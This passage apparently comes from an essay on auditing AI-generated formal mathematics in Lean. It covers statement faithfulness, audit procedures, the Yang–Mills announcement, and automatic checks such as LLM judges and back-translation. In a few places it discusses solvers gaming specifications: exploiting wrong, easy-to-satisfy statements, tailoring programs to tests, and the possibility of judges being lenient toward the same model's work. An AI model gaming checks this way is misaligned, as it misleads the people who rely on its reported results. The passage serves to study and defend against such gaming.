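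The bug in the Chapar storage system fits Fetzer's description. The system's proofs assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, and no proof could have shown that real networks behave that way.

Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematical questions. Suppose you want to check mechanically that a formal statement $S$ means the same as a question $Q$ in ordinary language. In their view, such a check can compare only formal objects, so you first have to write $Q$ formally as $S'$. A computer may then be able to prove that $S$ and $S'$ are equivalent, but you still need to know that $S'$ means the same as $Q$, which is the same problem you had with $S$. A third formal version would need the same check, so at some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means the same as $Q$.

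No proof can establish that a formal statement is faithful to the English, but a machine may still be able to provide evidence that it is. A language model can compare a Lean statement with the English directly, without a formal version of the English. The two-model test in *Beyond Compilation* did this and usually agreed with human reviewers. Kallel and El Louadi argue that any such score depends on human judgements about earlier statements and can't certify the translation of a new question. That is true, but it is also true of human experts, whose reading of a new statement we trust because of how well they read earlier ones.

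The remaining human judgement can also be small. For the Riemann Hypothesis, people only had to judge whether a few definitions in a one-line Mathlib statement had their usual meanings. Many mathematicians now trust a proof that no human has read, which counts against the strong form of the 1979 argument. The argument works better for the statement, which is short enough for people to read, doubt and use.

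But a small judgement isn't always reliable. The misread lemma about $L_n$ was a single inequality, and Tao approved it because it looked right. Kallel and El Louadi make the more modest and convincing point that as proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the reading of the statement, and less independent evidence supports that reading. A mathematician who works on a lemma for months has many chances to notice that it is the wrong one, whereas AlphaProof's proof arrived half an hour after Tao posted the task.

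### Is translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this correctly in every case. Bastounis and colleagues claim that faithfully translating mathematics into Lean is harder than the halting problem, and even "harder than any computational problem".

Their example is a textbook that defines a number without showing that it exists. Take a polynomial $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)$ with whole-number coefficients. Let $n^*$ be the smallest natural number $n$ for which $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$ has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and let $r=1/(n^*+1)$. The textbook then remarks that, obviously,

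$$(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1 .$$

The algebra holds for any number, but $r$ may not exist. If $p=x_1+x_2+n-1$, the equation has solutions for $n=0$ and $n=1$ but not for $n=2$, so $n^*=2$ and $r=\tfrac13$. If $p=x_1+x_2-n$, then $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$ is always a solution, so neither $n^*$ nor $r$ exists. Lean will still accept a proof, because the Mathlib function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes $n^*=0$ and $r=1$, and the theorem becomes $4=4$.

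Bastounis and colleagues consider the whole infinite list of such polynomials, with $k$ at least 9. They prove that no program can correctly determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether $n^*$ exists, even if it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

The proof uses a classic theorem about equations in whole numbers, which lets you build, for any program, a polynomial whose equation has a solution at $n$ exactly when the program stops on input $n$. For that polynomial, $n^*$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. The oracle can tell you whether the program stops on any one input. But if the program stops on all of them, you could ask about $n=0,1,2,\dots$ forever without learning that $n^*$ does not exist, and the theorem being proved rules out every other method too.

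Definitions of $n^*$ with more layers of "for every" and "there is" give harder problems, and there is no hardest one. The slogan refers to all of these problems together. A translator that always answers, never makes a mistake, and recognizes every case in which no faithful translation exists would have to solve them all. The result uses the standard model of computation, the Turing machine, so it covers any program on an ordinary computer.

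The theorem rules out a single method that works for every polynomial, which implies very little about whether one short statement is faithful. For any one polynomial the answer is either yes or no, so it is trivial to write a program that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which answer that is. There are individual polynomials that nobody could settle, because no fixed set of sound axioms settles every case, but people routinely prove that particular definitions make sense.

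The textbook's meaning in the example is clear, so the difficulty also isn't really one of translation. The open question is whether its author was entitled to assume that $n^*$ exists, and someone reading the book in English faces the same question. A translator can leave it open by writing the assumption into the theorem: if $n$ is the smallest number for which the equation has no solution, then $r=1/(n+1)$ satisfies the identity. Bastounis and colleagues don't allow this. They count any translation that Lean accepts as a mistranslation if $n^*$ doesn't exist, so the translator first has to determine whether it does. That isn't necessary if a faithful statement only has to carry over the textbook author's assumptions and make them explicit.

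According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded to the paper by saying that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This response addresses the Navier–Stokes mismatch but not the theorem.

The paper has better evidence that translation is hard in practice. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community then read the files. In one book, where Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as formalized, Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry folder, the system seemed to have proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. These remarks come from a discussion thread and aren't a systematic audit,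 but the commenters found serious faults using only the released files.

### What would access to the model add?

Access to the model isn't essential for checking a theorem, because the validity of the proof and the faithfulness of its statement depend only on the files. With the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), outsiders could run the model again, plant contradictions in its tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did with coding tests, and measure how often it exploits them. They could use that rate to judge how suspicious to be of the model's work in general, but they would still have to check each result.

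You can learn more about a particular result from the model's written reasoning. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, prefers models that display their reasoning because he can see how they interpreted his question and what simplifications they made, both of which are sometimes wrong. If Aletheia's responses to the Erdős problems had specified at the top which kind of completeness they were about, a reviewer could have rejected some of them without reading the proof. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and a company's summary of it can leave out more, so the reasoning is most useful for deciding what to check.

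Companies can also release many records without releasing the model. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, consists of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without payment and have no power over their decisions. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It encourages them to add the model's first outputs, before anyone cleaned them up. When a company releases many results at once, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. (AGMAI would prefer companies not to try advanced problems on private models at all.)

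Some authors already publish such records. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The article points out that this takes a lot of time and may become impractical as people use AI for more of their work.

The number of failures matters most before anyone has read the formal statements. Suppose again that a share $r$ of specifications is wrong and easy to satisfy, and that the solver passes all of those. If it passes a share $P$ of everything it attempts, the share of its passes that answer the wrong question is

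$$\frac{r}{P}.$$

With $r=3\%$, a company that reports ten passes from 20 attempts should expect 6% of those passes to be wrong. If the ten passes came from 200 attempts, it should expect 60% to be wrong. The ten files could look equally convincing in both cases.

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 cost less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI's record on First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems set by outside experts, was easier to judge because the company says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran its model on all ten. For the October release, The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* lists 372 groups of results. These came from about 4,000 attempted problems, so if each group answers one problem, roughly one problem in eleven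 led to a result.

Once someone has established that a formal statement is faithful, a proof that a solver finds on its thousandth attempt is as good as one it finds on its first. With a noisy assay, the number of failures matters. If a laboratory tests 200 useless compounds, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. Someone reading a report on those ten alone couldn't tell that the other 190 had been tested.

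| Result | Doubt | What helps to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Is the proof valid? | The output itself, run through several kernels |
| Theorem | Is the statement faithful? | The output itself, plus earlier versions of the statement to show what changed |
| Code | Does the program fail on untested inputs? | The output itself, run on new tests |
| Code | Did the solver tailor the program to the tests? | Prompts, changes to the tests, and logs of failed runs |
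| Assay | Did the instrument detect what the report claims? | Raw measurements and instrument settings |
| Assay | Did the sample pass by luck? | The number of samples tested, and repeat measurements |
| Assay | Did the researchers pick the threshold after seeing the readings? | A dated protocol |

Readers therefore need to know the history of a specification to judge an assay, but not to judge a theorem. If a solver weakened a Lean statement five times before proving it, a careful reader can still judge the final version on its own. But if a laboratory lowered its pass mark until something passed, its final report may look exactly like one from a laboratory that fixed its mark in advance.

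Incomplete records limited the re-analyses of both the A-Lab and the MatterGen materials. But even complete records don't help if the measurement can't distinguish between rival explanations, as with the A-Lab's compound of tin and antimony.

All these records come from an organization that wants people to believe the result. If a company reports 200 failures, a reader can't tell from the list whether there were actually 2,000. Access to the model is most useful here, because an outsider could run the published prompts on a random sample of the problems and see whether the success rate is close to the reported one. The company could allow such a check without publishing the weights, by letting an independent examiner use the model or read the logs.

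### Yang–Mills: an announcement with nothing to check

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a result but released neither the proof nor the formal statement. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians don't know that the quantum version of the theory is well defined. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a proof that, for any compact simple gauge group (the symmetries that determine the version of the theory), the quantum theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero (quoted in Douglas 2004, *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*). OpenAI claimed only the existence part.

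Woit (2026), in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, quotes OpenAI's timeline. The company's models had produced a proof in ordinary language by 9 September, but it waited to release anything until the Lean formalization was complete. The formalization was finished on 16 October, and OpenAI then gave the material to five physicists, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, who wanted to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof was correct before they released it. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on 27 October quotes AGMAI's objection that OpenAI's stated reason for waiting no longer applied, so there was "no scientific reason" for further delay.

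On 10 November the committee announced that it was satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the formalization corresponded to the problem. They still withheld the prose proof, and wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This division of work was reasonable, because the kernel could check the proof while the physicists concentrated on the specification. Until the code was published, however, outsiders had to take both the proof and the specification on trust.

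Once the code was public, people could examine the specification. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (Woit, 2026), the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit quotes a clause from Jaffe and Witten's official problem text. The clause rules out "weak-existence (compactness)" as an answer to the existence question unless the solver also proves more about the limit, for example that it has a mass gap and satisfies the axioms.

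Compactness arguments show that some of the approximations in a sequence converge to a limit, but they may not show that this limit is the only one or what it is like. For example, the sequence $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, so some of its terms must converge to a limit. But the odd-numbered terms converge to $1$ and the even-numbered terms to $-1$, so the sequence as a whole has no limit. Woit says that OpenAI has proved this weak kind of existence and hasn't established a mass gap or anything comparable. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it proves neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit (the theory on all of space rather than in a finite box).

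Woit is a hostile critic who calls the manuscript "slop", but his objection rests on a sentence that anyone can read. The objection may not be decisive, because the clause mentions the axioms (the standard conditions for a quantum field theory) as well as the mass gap. If the Lean statement requires the limiting theory to satisfy enough of those axioms, the exclusion may not apply. A specialist can check which properties the statement includes by reading it.

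Jaffe, who co-wrote the question, was on the committee and could judge the answer. With Erdős 728, the question's author was not available. Mint quotes Edward Witten, Jaffe's co-author, as calling the proof a "very important milestone". Both men's approval supports the committee's reading, but it doesn't answer Woit's point about the clause, and OpenAI itself had convened the committee.

By late November the committee had released the 1,147 pages as well. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026) describes how the committee defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. That defence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had already distributed the claim. The announcement circulated for two weeks without a formal statement that critics could test it against, and for about a month without the written argument.

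The documents also covered a more ambitious claim, which OpenAI had described as a "unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". Woit says that the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. If he is right, OpenAI's description is wrong even if the proof contains no errors.

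## What must a human auditor read, and who can read it?

The physicists who vetted OpenAI's Yang–Mills result received about a million lines of Lean, but only a small part of a file like that affects whether the theorem is the right one. The audit surface of a released work is the part a person must read to judge whether its specification is faithful to the question asked.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, worked out what a person must read to decide what theorem a file proves: the theorem's statement, any assumptions left unproved, and the definitions in the statement. Those definitions use other definitions, so the reader follows them down to something already trusted. The reader can skip lemmas and definitions that appear only in the proof, because the kernel has checked that the proof uses them correctly.

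### Short statements and private definitions

The part of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 that a human must audit is very small if you measure it by length. Kallel and El Louadi counted 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. OpenAI had put the statements in twelve separate files so that people could find them. The file for Connes's rigidity conjecture has 223 lines, and all twelve would total about 1,700 lines if the average line length were the same.

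But the twelve files also contain 218 definitions that OpenAI's model wrote to support 38 theorem statements. More than half of these definitions are in three files. The file on spherical codes (sets of points on a sphere that keep a minimum distance apart) has 60, the file on the closest vector problem (finding the point of a grid nearest to a given point) has 40, and the file on Connes's conjecture has 22. The closest vector file includes its own versions of a Turing machine and of NP, a standard class of computational problems. The statements about Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups need only three definitions each.

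These counts come from a preprint. A company blog post, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), independently says the repository lists twelve main results and only the three standard axioms, but it doesn't give sizes or count definitions. Kallel and El Louadi point out that bytes are a crude measure of reading effort and that they haven't weighted the definitions by difficulty.

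Private definitions take longer to audit because nobody has tested them. Mathematicians have proved many theorems from a typical Mathlib definition, and a serious mistake in it would probably have made some of those theorems fail. A private definition may appear in only one proof, which the kernel will accept whether or not the definition means what its name suggests. If reading a line of Lean takes a minute and comparing a private definition with the literature takes two hours, a 300-line statement written entirely in Mathlib's terms takes five hours to audit, while a 30-line one with ten private definitions takes more than twenty.

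Pollack thought reading a formal statement would be no harder than reading the theorem in a journal. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, whose formal version looks much like the ordinary one. He also assumed that mathematicians would build shared libraries, since nobody redefines the natural numbers for every new theorem. Kallel and El Louadi accordingly recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the statement files longer. They don't count how many of the 218 definitions had a counterpart in Mathlib, so it isn't clear how much doing so would have helped.

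### An audit, step by step

Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) proposes a procedure for checking large formal proofs. The auditor reruns the proof, transfers it to a more trustworthy proof assistant, and then reads only what that system reports at the end: its display settings, its axioms, and the final theorem with its definitions. Adams wanted auditors to assume bad intent. To show why, he altered a piece of code from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture so that the proof assistant HOL Light accepted a false statement. He printed the altered code in his paper and challenged readers to find the trick. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives similar advice and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

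An invented example shows how an audit works. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a company releases a Lean proof that it calls Goldbach's conjecture, with this private definition and theorem:

$$P(n):\ \text{no } d \text{ with } 1<d<n \text{ divides } n$$

$$\text{for every natural number } n \text{ there are } p,q \text{ with } P(p),\ P(q)\ \text{and}\ p+q=2n .$$

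1. Isolate the theorem. Copy the statement and its definitions into a file that imports only Mathlib, and use a comparison tool to confirm that the released proof proves exactly this statement. Otherwise you may read one theorem while the kernel has checked another.
2. List the axioms. Lean prints them on request. If there is one beyond the usual three, the theorem depends on an extra assumption, which you also have to read.
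3. Unfold every definition. Here $P$ leads to divisibility and "less than", which are in Mathlib, so you can stop. You also have to look for custom notation, since an author can change what a symbol means. In HOL Light, Adams proved a theorem that appears on screen as "there is an $x$ that everything equals". The trick was a variable whose name contained the symbols for "for every $y$".
4. Compare each definition with the standard notion. A prime number is at least 2, and $P$ has no such condition.
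5. Test edge cases. $P(0)$ and $P(1)$ are both true, because there is no $d$ between 1 and either of them. So 0 and 1 count as prime.
6. Compare the quantifiers and hypotheses with the source. Goldbach's conjecture starts at 4, but the formal theorem also covers 0 and 2.

The theorem is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture. It allows a trivial answer for any even number that is one more than a prime, such as $8=1+7$, so proving it leaves the conjecture open for those numbers.

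The last step alone could have exposed the fault. With real primes, the theorem would be false for 0 and 2, since the smallest sum of two primes is 4. So if the kernel accepted a proof, the definition of a prime must be wrong. Someone who only tested whether the theorem was plausible would miss both mistakes, because the faulty definition makes the extra cases true ($0=0+0$ and $2=1+1$). If the company had used Mathlib's definition of a prime, nobody could have proved the theorem, and the missing condition would have been discovered.

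For comparing definitions and hypotheses, Kallel and El Louadi offer six categories of mismatch as a checklist:

| Category | What the auditor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier scope | Does each quantity depend only on what the source allows? | Green 16, where one number had to fit every $N$ |
| Reformulated target | Does a short argument lead back to the original? | Kepler's conjecture, stated for a finite container |
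| Private definition | Does it agree with the standard notion? | $P$ above, which admits 0 and 1 |
| Restricted domain | Does the statement leave out anything the source covers? | Property (T), tested only on Hilbert spaces in one universe |
| Hypothesis met by construction | Do the objects in the proof really satisfy the condition? | The dispute over OpenAI's groups |
| Encoding | Does the model of computation behave like the standard one? | The closest vector problem, with its own Turing machines |

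Kallel and El Louadi say the category "hypothesis met by construction" takes the most work to audit, because the auditor can't settle it by reading the statement. But the kernel has already checked that the hypothesis is met, as in the Connes dispute, so any remaining fault should be in a definition.

The checklist also has no entry for contradictory hypotheses, a hypothesis that the formalizer dropped, or an answer that the solver supplied. It doesn't cover a Mathlib definition that is correct but differs from the source's, either, as in Erdős 274, where `Partition` allowed overlapping subgroups. Kallel and El Louadi don't claim that the list is complete, and they haven't tried it on a large collection.

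Adams tried his own audit procedure on the main part of the Kepler proof, which is about 450,000 lines long and took 3.5 hours to rerun on an ordinary computer. He transferred the proof to two other systems, found that it had added no axioms, and confirmed that the final theorem was the same. That theorem established the Kepler conjecture on the assumption that three large computer calculations were correct, and the calculations had separate formal proofs. Adams reviewed only the theorem's conclusion, because the assumptions expand into expressions so large that reading them would have been a huge task. An auditor of the whole project wouldn't have to read them, since an assumption drops out of the final theorem once somebody has proved it. Splitting a proof into parts can therefore give an auditor much more to read, unless the auditor also checks that the parts fit together. Adams said his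 audit wasn't independent, because he had worked on the project.

### Who does the reading?

*Formal Conjectures* requires every contribution to have a human reviewer who is an expert in Lean and knows the relevant mathematics. Earlier errors show why both are needed. A topologist unfamiliar with Lean could miss that `3/2` can equal 1 there, and without knowing topology, a Lean expert could miss that the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture needs Hausdorff spaces.

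Before the collection's release in May 2025, six people, including core maintainers of Mathlib, also audited its general setup and first set of problems. *Formal Conjectures* calls the audit independent, but credits one of the six, Bhavik Mehta, with the early ideas that shaped the project.

This is more review than most formal statements get, but errors still get through. At least 14 of the 100 statements in the later audit were unfaithful. Tao had both kinds of expertise when he approved the lemma about $L_n$.

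Reviewers can make their corrections last by sending them back to the source. When a formalizer finds that an Erdős problem is ambiguous or trivially false, the maintainers report it, and Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on his website. The next person to attempt the problem, with or without Lean, then starts from a better statement of it. The project does something similar with definitions. It keeps 251 files of material that Mathlib lacks and gradually contributes it to Mathlib, where other people review and reuse it.

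### Can auditors keep up?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that they can't. Suppose a company has a computing budget $B$ and each machine-checked claim costs $g$ to produce. The experts in a field can spare $H$ hours, and an audit takes $a$ hours. Over any period,

$$\text{claims produced}\le\frac{B}{g}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{claims audited}\le\frac{H}{a}.$$

AI systems are making $g$ very small. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, about $200 per result (Kallel and El Louadi give $2,000 per problem). Its total excludes training the model and the human work on the manuscripts. But $H$ hardly changes, because only the few people who research von Neumann algebras could audit a claim about them, and nobody pays them to do it.

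Readers used to check a theorem's statement almost by accident while reading its proof. To follow a proof line by line, you have to understand the objects in it, so you would probably notice if the theorem were about the wrong ones. Mathematicians also learn techniques from reading proofs. Someone who reads only a formal statement gets neither benefit, so it is harder to find volunteers to check one.

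The backlog could grow quickly. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code. If an average audit takes three days, which is only a guess, auditing them all would take one person 870 working days, or about four years. No single person could do it anyway, because the theorems come from many fields.

To illustrate the bottleneck, Kallel and El Louadi compare the Connes dispute with the same-day human check of OpenAI's unit distance counterexample in May. The contrast is weaker than it looks because, according to noze, OpenAI had sent the May proof privately to mathematicians, who were working on it before the announcement. The unit distance problem is also much easier to state, since it involves only points in the plane and the distances between them. The comparison does support one of Kallel and El Louadi's proposals, which is to make reading formal statements a named job,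 with credit and, where possible, pay. OpenAI recruited readers in May but recorded only a review by an AI system in August.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a better test. It was far longer than all ten of OpenAI's August proofs combined, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day because experts had already vetted the statement.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case. Its statement was already in Mathlib. Anthropic reports that its proof contains 29,511 theorems, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* says the proof took eleven days. *Formal Conjectures* supplied the statements for two other results announced in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps and a solution to Hopf's problem about the six-dimensional sphere. In both cases, people checked a formal proof against a statement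 that predated the announcement.

Shared definitions drive the effort of an audit towards zero, so Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they write that nothing does. If vetting a definition takes $v$ hours and $N$ theorems use it, the vetting takes $v/N$ hours per theorem. Somebody still has to spend the $v$ hours, but only once, and can do so before there is any proof to check.

The bottleneck remains for results that need new definitions. The five physicists spent 25 days on Yang–Mills, although they were also examining the proof. Famous conjectures are the most likely to be in Mathlib already and attract the most volunteers. An obscure result in a specialised field is likely to need its own definitions and to have few people willing to read them. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization avoids this difficulty by preferring problems that need little beyond Mathlib, perhaps a page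 of extra setup. Researchers don't have that choice if their subject isn't in the library.

The number of available hours isn't fixed either. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof, and Kallel and El Louadi accept that more mathematicians are learning Lean. They expect the shortage to last for years, but not forever.

### Reviewing programs and assays

In code review, a formal specification can reduce the reading from a whole program to a few lines. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI system that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. A reviewer can read this theorem in a minute, but seeing what is missing takes some thought. A program that leaves the data unchanged in both directions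 would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the library can open files from other programs, so the reviewer still needs to know what the test suite covers. Without a formal specification, the reviewer has to read the task description, the tests and the scripts that run them. Reading the expected outputs alone wouldn't have exposed the faulty scripts that Qi and colleagues found.

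A criterion that a laboratory sets for its own assay is the counterpart of a private definition. The A-Lab's criteria for "success" and "new" can each be stated in a sentence, but it took specialists in crystal structures to work out what could meet them. An established assay with a reference sample is easier to audit because other laboratories have already learned how it fails. The auditor still has to check whether it suits the question. Heart recordings, for example, were a standard measurement long before a trial showed they were a poor guide to survival.

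## Which automatic checks detect a wrong specification?

There are too few auditors to read every formal statement, so researchers have written programs to find the suspicious ones. Most of these programs would probably have accepted the misread lemma about $L_n$, though not all for the same reason.

### Translating the statement back into English

In back-translation, one language model translates the formal statement into ordinary English without seeing the original problem, and a second model compares the translation with the original. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) use this method in a project to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work of formulas. They first remove all comments from the Lean code, so the translator has to describe the code itself. For the formula $\Gamma(s)\Gamma(1-s)=\pi/\sin(\pi s)$, the translation should mention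 that $s$ isn't a whole number. The second model also gets a list of conditions that the reference work states only once.

Back-translation can reveal a dropped hypothesis or a swapped quantity, but it fails if the translator misreads the code the same way its author did. A model that sees `n^(3/2)` in the $L_n$ lemma may well write "$n$ to the power three halves", which matches the intended lemma. The method also can't find a fault in the source. If a typo has dropped two words from an Erdős problem, an accurate back-translation will lack the same two words.

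*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reran the back-translation test that had put the Herald system's accuracy on miniF2F at 97%. The test gave 97% again, but a manual check found 67% of the translations correct. So at least 30 of every 33 wrong translations had passed the test. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues decided against back-translation in *KELPS* (2025) because it lost some of the meaning and so added measurement errors.

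### Asking a language model to judge

A model can also compare the Lean statement with the English directly. In *ReForm* (2025), the best single judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave the right verdict on 85.8% of a human-checked set. One of the paper's judges rated 87.7% of ReForm's miniF2F translations faithful, and human reviewers rated 86.1% faithful. Such close totals can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

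Some judges check the statement piece by piece. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes one based on an earlier system, LeanScorer. The judge copies each condition and conclusion from the source into a list, compares each item with the Lean code, and looks for anything added or missing. A single serious inconsistency fails the statement. The judge runs three times, and the majority verdict decides.

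Mei and Douglas compared several judges with their own combined check, which uses a direct judge, back-translation and two mechanical tests. The first figure in each cell is the share of accepted statements that were wrong, and the second is the share of correct statements that the check flagged.

| Check | Special functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined check | 4.8%, 45% | 1.9%, 38% | 9.2%, 15% |
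| GPT-5.5, piece by piece | 10.8%, 54% | 4.0%, 31% | 12.6%, 28% |
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | 15.7%, 18% | 4.4%, 11% | 14.8%, 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 31.0%, 12% | 9.2%, 3% | 21.4%, 1% |

The combined check let through the fewest errors, but it flagged nearly half of the correct statements about special functions. That many false alarms is reasonable for a library that people will build on, provided somebody can deal with them. The first figures don't apply to other collections, because about 61% of the special-function statements were wrong, including some that the team had deliberately altered. A collection with fewer errors would have fewer among its accepted statements. GPT-5.5 was less reliable when it judged 16 statements at once, and its figure rose from 15.7% to 22.2%.

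Checking for specific types of error finds more of them but also raises many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models about six types of error in 92 problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of those it reported were real. It was much better at detecting wrong definitions and missing conditions than less explicit changes in meaning made in translation.

The value of an alarm also depends on the translator. Suppose a share $e$ of translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $f$ of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

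$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

*Beyond Compilation* gives an example in which the judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones ($m=f=10\%$). If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors, but that share falls to 8% if only 1% of the translations are wrong. The judge's grades can also be erratic. As the judge, GPT-5.2 gave 10 out of 10 to one translation and 2 to an almost identical one by another model.

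### Do translators and judges make the same mistakes?

Asking the same judge model again helps only with random errors. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score each statement three times and required at least two top marks. If DeepSeek-V3 misreads a convention the same way each time, all three scores will be wrong.

The usual remedy is to add a second judge from another company. Results in *Beyond Compilation* allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected only 17 of them. An expert checked 70 translations that both models had accepted and found 3 errors. At that rate, about 56 of the 1,309 accepted by both are wrong, so Gemini caught at most 17 of the roughly 73 errors that GPT-5.2 missed, or about a quarter.

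This may not come from shared misreadings, because Gemini was the more lenient judge overall and 3 errors in 70 is a small sample. But the second judge added much less protection than you would expect from an independent one. *Beyond Compilation* warns against treating the two models' agreement as independent confirmation, because earlier studies found that different language models make correlated errors.

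A judge might overlook the mistakes of a translator built on the same model. One of the translators in *Beyond Compilation* was an agent running on GPT-5.2, which was also one of the two judges. Another was Aristotle, from a different company. Human reviewers agreed with 67 of the 70 acceptances they checked for the agent and 44 of 46 for Aristotle (95.7% for both). Among translations that compiled, the judges caught about 90% of the agent's errors and 4 of Aristotle's 6. These results show no sign of extra leniency towards GPT-5.2's own work, but Aristotle's six errors are far too few to rule it out.

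Human reviewers can miss the same error as a model. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of $n\times n$ matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. The Lean version is therefore false, but Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave it 10 out of 10. GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

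### Proving that two formal versions agree

If a trusted formal version of the problem already exists, a program can check a new version by trying to prove that each implies the other. But ordinary logical equivalence is too easy to prove. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "$\sqrt2$ is irrational" are equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib proves both. When they accepted any proof that compiled, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs that weren't equivalent in meaning.

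A measure called BEq is meant to prevent this by restricting the proof. To compare statements A and B, the program assumes A and searches for a short proof of B, first with Lean's library search and then with a language model that may use only eleven proof commands. The proof must mention A. The program then repeats the search with A and B swapped. BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies, so everyone who runs it gets the same result.

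BEq rarely accepts a wrong pair, but it misses many right ones. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), it recognized 47% of the faithful translations of miniF2F problems and 16% of those from ProofNet, with one false acceptance in total. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the faithful translations in ProofNetVerif, compared with 30.9% for a simpler version using only the library search. BEq+ may reject a pair only because it didn't find a proof. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026), it failed on 39% of the pairs in a group labelled equivalent by consensus.

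BEq+ can also accept pairs it should reject, because a proof can mention A without needing it. Li and colleagues built 50 pairs to exploit this, for example by adding an unrelated true fact to a statement, and BEq+ accepted 44 of them. Their method fixes in advance which steps a proof may use to get from one statement to the other. The proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite with an equation from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in certain ways. A program then rejects any finished proof that breaks these rules.

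Any model can write the proofs, so a better prover can find more equivalent pairs without loosening the standard. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing them, the method accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81%) and none of 104 non-equivalent ones, though with so few non-equivalent pairs the true rate of false acceptance could still be around 3%. The team also changed the labels of some pairs to "non-equivalent", and it chose most of those pairs because its own tools hadn't accepted them. This makes the 81% higher than it would be on the original labels.

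None of these methods can detect a mistake that the trusted version also contains.

### Looking for counterexamples and contradictions

A program can look for faults in a formal statement without comparing it to the original question. It can try to prove the statement's negation, which would show that the statement is false, or derive a contradiction from its hypotheses, which would show that it is vacuous. Lean checks any proof the program finds, so nobody has to trust a judge. The proof assistant Isabelle has long had two tools for finding counterexamples: Nitpick, which searches systematically through small finite cases, and Quickcheck, which tries random values.

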